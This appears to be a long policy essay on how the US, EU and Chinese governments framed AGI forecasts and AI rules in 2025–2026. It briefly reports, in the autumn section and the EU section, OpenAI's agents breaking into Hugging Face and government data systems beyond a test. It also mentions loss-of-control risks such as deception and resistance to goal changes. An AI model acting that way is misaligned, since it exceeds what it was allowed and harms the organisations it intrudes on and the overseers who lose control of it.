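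The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, defined the prize in commercial terms: whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of its more than 90 measures concerned deregulation, data centres, energy and exports. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the Energy Department to build a platform for AI-assisted science on its national laboratories' supercomputers (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). In December he moved against state AI laws with an order that again gave "dominance" as a reason (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

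### What continued

Policy changed less than the language did. The renamed institute still tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it began to evaluate Chinese models. The Action Plan acknowledged that developers poorly understood the inner workings of frontier models. It called for research on interpreting and controlling these models, which would have fitted easily into Biden's order.

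Export controls also survived, though Trump loosened them. In May 2025 his officials scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but they kept the older restrictions on China. That summer they again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

The main losses were the reporting duty and official interest in AI's social harms, such as bias. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from cyber-attack.

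### Why did policy change in 2025?

The main reason was the change of party. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI. That same month the *Washington Post* reported that Trump's allies were drafting a replacement, with "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and "industry-led" bodies to evaluate models. Trump's officials carried out much of this, so they had probably settled the direction before he took office.

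DeepSeek's R1 model came too late to have caused the turn. The Chinese company released it on the day Trump revoked the order, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value a week later. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The release gave the administration an example of Chinese competition, but it could be used to support more than one policy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used it that month to argue for tighter export controls on chips.

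Industry influence is a plausible explanation, but the industry was divided. Trump's main AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from venture capital. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had employed Krishnan, said he backed Trump partly because Biden's officials had told him that a few large companies would control AI. Anthropic wanted testing and strict export controls, and in October 2025 Sacks accused it of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Industry influence therefore better explains which business figures the White House listened to than why it listened to business.

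Public opinion does not explain the turn. Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. The share rose to 52% in 2023, the year of Biden's order, and was still 50% in 2025, when Trump shifted the focus from safety to winning a race.

### Does talk of a race imply that AGI is near?

While Jacob Helberg sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, he claimed that China was racing towards AGI. In 2025 he became an under secretary of state. Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Asked whether the United States could pause if that happened, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. He was at least taking the scenario seriously, but in Paris three months earlier he had said that AI would never replace human beings, which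 is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI.

Sacks and Krishnan wanted to win the race and rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Krishnan wrote that this idea had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively disproved it. Sacks argued that "doomer" forecasts had been wrong, since the leading models had similar scores and none was improving itself and pulling ahead of its rivals. He tended to measure victory by the share of the world market that used American chips and models.

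This position is coherent. If several companies remain closely matched and AI improves gradually, a country gains by selling as widely as it can. If AGI is near and will give its first owner a decisive advantage, computing power matters much more than market share. The two beliefs lead to opposite policies on chips, so chip policy is a better guide to officials' expectations than their speeches are. An official who expected such an AGI within three years would struggle to defend selling H200 chips to China.

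Chip policy is an imperfect test of whether officials thought AGI was near, because they had other reasons to sell. The Next Web noted in 2026 that chips and Chinese rare earths were part of the same negotiation. Trump could have thought AGI was near and still allowed the sales because he needed the minerals. But an opinion essay from the Daily Caller News Foundation reached a similar conclusion from the administration's 2026 publications and its treatment of Anthropic, arguing that the White House did not believe in superintelligence the way the heads of AI companies did.

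Talk of an AI race is therefore poor evidence that the speaker believes AGI is near. On a visit to Ireland on 13 September 2026, for example, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He did not say what winning would mean or when it would happen.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

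The White House then spent about a month arguing over how to regulate such releases, after denouncing this kind of regulation for more than a year, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text was nearly identical to a draft *Politico* had published on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

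Trump gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Trump set no minimum period and ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

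| Measure | Models covered | What developers do | Binding? | Dangers addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Above 10^26 operations of training compute | Report plans, security and test results | Yes | Weapons, cyber-attacks, evasion of human control |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Frontier models | Submit models for testing | No | The same, plus automated AI development |
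| Trump's order, June 2026 | Above a classified level of cyber ability | Give the government early access | No | Cyber-attacks |
| Companies' accord with Trump, September 2026 | The six signatories' frontier models | Set up internal controls and hire auditors | No | Safety in general |

Testing for ability should catch some dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. But a model could pass Trump's test while being good at biology or at deceiving its operators. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or 30 days proved too short. It noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the software-flaw clearinghouse Trump told it to set up.

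The White House did not present the order as a change of mind. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says Trump got rid of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies. Yet the Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks were similar to Biden's.

The administration was also willing to compel AI companies. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the Congressional Research Service cites its decision to make the company suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. This went further than anything in Biden's order, which required companies to report on their models but still allowed them to release them.

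Fear of cyber-attacks best explains the June order. The debate over the order followed the release of Mythos, and almost every clause in it concerns hacking. Officials didn't need to believe in AGI to want it, since a government would want to inspect a tool that can break into its networks even if AI never improved again. But in a memorandum three days later, Trump also required AI systems used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable". His officials had started to treat control as a practical problem, at least for the AI they used themselves.

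### "Super Intelligence" and the accord

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump blamed such warnings on unnamed "negative forces", though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. A week later he dismissed the idea that robots would attack people (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026)). On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026)), and that official US documents would now call the technology "super intelligence".

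Trump signed the renaming order on 29 September. It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) explained in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only federal agencies.

When Trump introduced the Action Plan in July 2025, he complained that he disliked anything "artificial" and asked for another name for AI. *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) argued that he had adopted the technology elite's view of AI as an intelligence that may surpass people. That may be true of the tone, but the name he wanted covers all AI, and the reason he gave for wanting it was simpler.

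On the same day as the order, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The one-page text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

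The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

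The deadlines are easy to check but also easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by the end of the year and give it very little to audit, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The pledges remain voluntary, and in substance they resemble the industry-led evaluation that Trump's allies had planned in 2024. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

### Guardrails with Xi

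Trump's remarks about an AI agreement with China changed several times in 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, he said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). On 24 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

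Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The two statements are compatible because a deal between two governments does not set global rules.

The most specific result came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets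 in seconds is still involved. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Ordoñez found few concrete outcomes from the trip (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

A commentator in Townhall (2026) argued in May that Biden's first AI talks with China, in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing because neither side had leverage. Faster progress, the commentator said, had since given both a reason to cooperate. This is a little unfair to Biden, who got the nuclear statement six months after Geneva. But the argument about shared danger may explain why a president so opposed to regulation kept returning to the subject.

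Trump's comment that "Super Intelligence" "may be too super" is the closest he has come to publicly expressing concern about the technology's power. The Russian state outlet RT had already reported in mid-October that he warned against letting AI become "too super" (*Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»*, 2026), so the comment was not a response to the Shenzhen meeting. In early November, between that warning and the later comment, he declared himself "100 percent in favor" of superintelligence (Previty (2026), in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). These remarks are rhetoric rather than forecasts, because none of them includes a date or a probability.

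### What moved Trump in the autumn?

Incidents involving AI agents are a likely cause of the accord. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by late September the news site Nextgov/FCW had reported that they had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Internal controls and outside audits are a reasonable remedy for companies that cannot keep their agents confined to a test.

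Politics could also explain these events. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, soon after a former Anthropic researcher's warning had reached a huge audience. A public ceremony with company heads let the administration reassure people without passing a law, and Vice President Vance praised working with companies over regulating them there (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the election cannot explain why officials set deadlines a month after the vote. Continued worry about the incidents fits the deadlines better, as does pressure from companies such as Anthropic that had wanted more than a one-page promise.

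## What does the European Commission expect, and what does EU law assume?

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and "now we expect this to happen already next year". The EU's main law on AI gives no date for this, and companies would have the same duties under it if AGI never arrived.

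### An argument about budgets

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the current plan ends in 2027. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) argues for a more flexible successor. Von der Leyen said that 90% of the money is allocated from the start and built-in flexibilities are worth less than 4%. AI was her first example of why this is a problem, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

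Her argument does not depend on AI reaching any particular level in 2026. Expectations had moved by 24 years in about five, so the new forecast might be as wrong as the old one, which is also a reason to keep money in reserve. She came close to saying this when she added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. But she still gave 2026 as the Commission's forecast, although without a probability.

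She did not say who "we" were or where 2050 came from. In 2019, during the budget negotiations, the Commission's expert group on AI wrote that many scientific challenges stood in the way of general AI, but gave no date in that passage. The year 2050 resembles outside forecasts of the time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model had a median of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy and, according to Negele and colleagues, gave about an 8% chance of it by 2030. If the Commission relied on forecasts like this, it had reduced a wide range to a single year, which made the later change look more dramatic.

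### Where "next year" came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the claim. The Commission eventually supplied its sources in response to a freedom-of-information request (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025). On 10 November the group published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. The letter had 73 signatories at first (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025) and more than 200 a week later (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

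The signatories said she had relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They called the men's claims marketing, driven by "profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof" (text reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). The complaint about profit is fair, since all three men's companies sell AI or the chips it runs on. But formal proof is the wrong standard, because no forecast could meet it, including a forecast that AGI is decades away.

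The letter's account of the sources also seems incomplete. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission named a fourth person, Yoshua Bengio, and cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. Bengio is an academic who has spent years warning about AI, so his views are hard to dismiss as marketing. But he told the US Senate in 2023 that human-level AI might take anything from a few years to a few decades, a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's. Of the four, Amodei is the most likely source of the date, because two months before the speech his company had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

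The council then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. A Commission spokesperson said staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link raises the possibility that officials gathered some of the evidence after the speech, when they had to answer the request, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast was right.

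The Commission did not retract the statement but gave it a weaker meaning. A spokesperson said it meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Responsible planning, the spokesperson added, meant "preparing for different scenarios". This describes a planning assumption, which is difficult to reconcile with the speech's "now we expect this to happen".

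### Did the forecast come true?

The table shows separately whether the forecast was well supported and whether it came true, because a badly supported forecast can still come true. The answers depend on what "approach human reasoning" means.

| Reading of the claim | Was it well founded in May 2025? | Had it come true by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI reasons about as well as people on problems with checkable answers | Fairly well | Yes |
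| AI reasons about as well as people in general, including in matters of judgement | Weakly | Only in part |
| AI matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |

On the first reading, von der Leyen was right and possibly too cautious. Negele and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and ranked among the world's best competitive programmers. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the second reading, the models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments and designing useful evaluations counts against her. The third reading describes AGI, which had not been achieved.

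The forecasts available in May 2025 didn't make it reasonable to expect AGI in 2026 either. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a higher chance in late 2024, roughly 25% by 2027, according to Negele and colleagues. An official could have cited either figure as a reason to prepare for AGI, but not as a reason to expect it the next year.

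The scientists were therefore right that the Commission had not supported its claim. But they were premature in calling it "inaccurate" seven weeks before the year in question began, and on the narrowest reading they were wrong.

### AGI in the AI Continent Action Plan

A month before the speech, the Commission had stated a similar expectation in its AI Continent Action Plan. It wrote that the next generation of frontier models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which it described as matching human capabilities on highly complex and diverse tasks. It gave no date for AGI, and the word "towards" leaves open how close to AGI those models would come.

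Shrishak and Birhane, who signed the letter, argue that this passage turned speculation into policy, and that the public is paying for it. They point out that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, argues that the EU is copying an American strategy of building computing power in pursuit of AGI, with far less private capital, and would do better to develop specialised models for particular industries.

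These are serious objections to the spending, but they may overstate how much of it depends on AGI. European companies and hospitals would also need computing power for ordinary AI. The planned facilities also look too small and too late for a government that expected human-level AI in 2026. Negele and colleagues describe three to five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, due in 2027 or 2028. Five would have about half a million chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The plan draws on InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Negele and colleagues count only about €7 billion of this as new public money.

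### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The law developed separately from these forecasts. In April 2021, the Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A large language model does not fit this scheme, because the same model can screen applicants, filter spam or write poetry. If only the companies using such a model had legal duties, they would be responsible for flaws they could not inspect.

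National governments had begun discussing this gap in late 2021, a year before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made it much harder to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European developers. A compromise in December 2023 gave all developers of general-purpose models some basic duties, such as documenting their models, and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

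### How the systemic-risk category works

A general-purpose model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

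The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers evidence such as how autonomous the model is and how many people use it. This should help it cover dangerous models that are trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes, without a new law.

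The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the EU threshold and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about one and a half times. A cluster just large enough to fall under the order's reporting rule, running at 40% of its full speed, could train a model to the EU threshold in about three days.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

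None of this depends on a date for AGI. Negele and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets a much lower bar than AGI, since a model can meet it without being able to do economically valuable work. The standard for a model with systemic risk is higher, but it compares the model with other models rather than with people. The best existing models would stay in that category if progress stopped tomorrow, and an AGI put on the EU market next year would also be in it.

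This last condition is the Act's most important assumption. The duties apply to models that companies place on the market, and the Act's preamble largely exempts a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. AGI would probably exist first inside the company that built it, perhaps for months, while it helped to develop its successor. EU legislators wrote rules for dangerous products, and those rules suit a publicly available model better than one used only inside the company.

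### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk. To fill in that detail, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

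The code requires every signatory to assess its most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, self-improvement and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

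For each risk, a developer must define levels of danger, usually by what a model can do, and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. It must then test the model, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must take further measures, such as delaying or restricting a release, before going ahead.

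Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of danger any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The Commission is asking companies for more careful forecasts than its own president gave. These forecasts are also more useful, because each concerns a specific capability.

The main weakness is that a developer largely chooses its own levels and decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those choices only if its staff understand the models as well as the developer does.

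### Who enforces the rules?

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor developers, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and bar it from the EU market. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best way to learn about unreleased models.

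The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Negele and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute and its parent department had at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking the technology. The AI Office's starting budget of €46 million was less than half the institute's initial £100 million. The AI Office also has less flexibility over pay and no mandate for national security, which remains with the member states. But the British institute has no comparable legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

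Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel to advise on systemic risks and on which models belong in the category, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office the formal warnings that may lead to a designation.

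In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, Agence Europe reported in *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. In June, the American government made the company block access to its latest models on national-security grounds. Von der Leyen responded at a G7 meeting that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Although the Commission can keep a model out of Europe, it has no comparable power to make the American government allow access to one.

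### A plan for AGI

Negele and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that Europe's access to leading models was not guaranteed. Their report, published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found Europe unprepared for AGI. European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China. Europe's leverage came mainly from the size of the EU market and the role of European companies in making the machines that produce advanced chips.

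They recommended an "AGI Preparedness Report" rather than a crash programme. They wanted von der Leyen to commission it from someone with both political standing and technical credibility, ideally within six months. The report would address how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. Their model was Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

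Draghi's report is a mixed precedent. Negele and colleagues cite a count in which the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations after a year. They argue that a report is still the right first step, because a mistaken investment of hundreds of billions of euros would be worse than a short delay. This is persuasive for data centres, which could turn out to be the wrong kind or in the wrong place, but less so for hiring technical staff, which they say is mostly a matter of political will.

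They also help explain why the EU has moved faster on law than on money. A qualified majority of governments can pass rules on AI, but decisions on taxation and the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, so one government can block them. The next seven-year budget, which von der Leyen was promoting when she made her forecast, will be better evidence of what member states expect than the forecast was.

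Independent experts have since tried to supply a plan. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written between May and September, covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and the resilience of public institutions. No EU institution commissioned it, so it lacks the official backing that made Draghi's report hard to ignore.

### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen's emphasis had changed by her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence, but now she said Europe did not need to develop the leading models to benefit most from them (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, 2026). She warned about models that improve themselves and called for Europe to "pace the frontier". She also planned to bring the leading American laboratories together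 to discuss the risks, and promised closer work on safety with Canada and Britain (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

She again relied on company heads, telling the Parliament that chief executives were saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied Amodei's language almost wholesale. Critics had objected in 2025 that she believed the same people when they said AI was advancing quickly. The executives' later warning deserves somewhat more weight, because it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and because slowing down could cost the companies money.

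The Commission's economic plans still focus on AI adoption. On 30 November its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave von der Leyen a non-binding blueprint for spreading AI through European industry by 2030, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). The blueprint had been due in March, and CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026) links the change of date to AI's rapid progress.

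Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness in September but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines". He also asked what Europe would do if a developer could not show that people would keep meaningful control of a system. Under the AI Act, the Commission could order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but the company could keep running it in the United States.

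## Does the Chinese government expect AGI soon, and is it a state goal?

In 2025 von der Leyen gave a year for the arrival of human-level AI. China's leaders have made no comparable public statement. Since 2023 they have called for the development of what English-language newspapers often translate as AGI, but whether they mean AGI depends partly on how one reads the Chinese term.

### The translation problem

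The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general", in the sense of usable for many purposes, and the rest means "artificial intelligence". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English translations: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who calls for 通用人工智能 may therefore want machines that match people (AGI) or only better chatbots (general-purpose AI).

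Chinese definitions don't settle the matter. The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide quotes, described 通用人工智能 as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition doesn't compare the system with people, and on a generous reading the best models of 2026 already meet it. A translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rendered the term as "general purpose AI" in one Chinese text and noted that "AGI" was also a possible translation. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also at CSET, put the Chinese term first among the misconceptions they discuss in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*.

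The surrounding words often show what 通用 means. In June 2025 China's industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用 large models and industry-specific ones. Here 通用 must mean "general-purpose", because the ministry contrasted it with "specialised". Other passages make sense only if the writer meant something more ambitious.

### The 2017 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina published it in English as *Full Translation* (2017) less than two weeks later. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, China was to catch up with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

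China's 2030 goal for AI concerns rank and revenue and is not a forecast of AGI. The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by then. The industry passed that figure in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. If both figures count the same companies, China met the revenue target five years early and without AGI.

Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, makes the most detailed case that AGI is a state goal, and it starts with this plan. Johnson quotes a passage on "data-driven" 通用人工智能 (AGI) "mathematical models and theory", but then contradicts the quotation by writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The State Council did use it, but as a subject of research, not as something to build by a given year.

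CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes work at about 30 organisations on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, all fields named in the plan. It argues that China regarded this work as moving towards general AI. But states fund much research that they don't expect to succeed soon.

### The Politburo's call of April 2023

The Politburo, the Communist Party's body of 24 senior leaders, took up the term in late April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a statement after its quarterly meeting on the economy, it told officials to "attach importance to" (重视) developing 通用人工智能, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against risks. Heide notes that no earlier statement from a Politburo meeting had promoted the technology.

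The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the Politburo's term as AGI and explained it as a more powerful version of current AI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* also read it as AGI, and asked what would have to happen before China could declare that it had achieved AGI. The Politburo had given no test for this, so officials could claim success for almost any capable model, and nobody could say whether they were behind schedule.

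Heide's own conclusion was more careful. He saw a shift towards the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were developing, which in 2023 meant large models. The timing supports him, because ChatGPT had just succeeded abroad and the Chinese government had good commercial reasons to want an equivalent, whatever it thought about human-level AI.

### What the cities did

The clearest example of the state paying for AGI predates the Politburo's statement. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Johnson reports that its task was basic research on "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities, so "general-purpose AI" would be a poor translation here.

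After the Politburo meeting, the city published measures to promote 通用人工智能 that mostly offered practical help to companies training large models. Officials described the need for computing power as "urgent". They planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing power, and also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine initial members, would supply training data. The city also wanted research on making models follow human intentions, and security assessments of models that could influence public opinion on a large scale.

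Johnson points to another line in the measures, about "exploring new paths" (探索新路径) to 通用人工智能 through brain-inspired systems and AI with a physical body. That sounds like AGI, but the line appears among many measures that would help sell ordinary chatbots.

Other local governments used the term more loosely. Inner Mongolia, which hosts large clusters of data centres, held a 通用人工智能 competition in December 2023 that attracted more than 120 companies. Anhui province held another for more than 300 teams, and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Both competitions were for applications of AI. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering five subfields, including brain-inspired and "embodied" intelligence. Local officials have an incentive to attach the Politburo's phrase to industrial projects they already wanted, so the number of such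 programmes is weak evidence of how many people in government are trying to build AGI.

### The study session and "AI Plus"

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told members to seize the initiative and "win the advantage" in AI, which one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* summed up as "game on for AI supremacy". But the title of the official account includes the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications" (突出应用导向). The account is available in English as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi also asked for new laws and for a system of technology monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to the translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

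Helen Toner of CSET told DigiChina that she was struck by how little had changed. The account of the session did not mention AGI, superintelligence, large language models, reasoning models or agents. Johnson nevertheless calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, because it came soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1 and because Xi wanted advances in basic theory as well as applications. The account gives this reading little support, since Politburo members had used the term AGI two years earlier and could have used it again.

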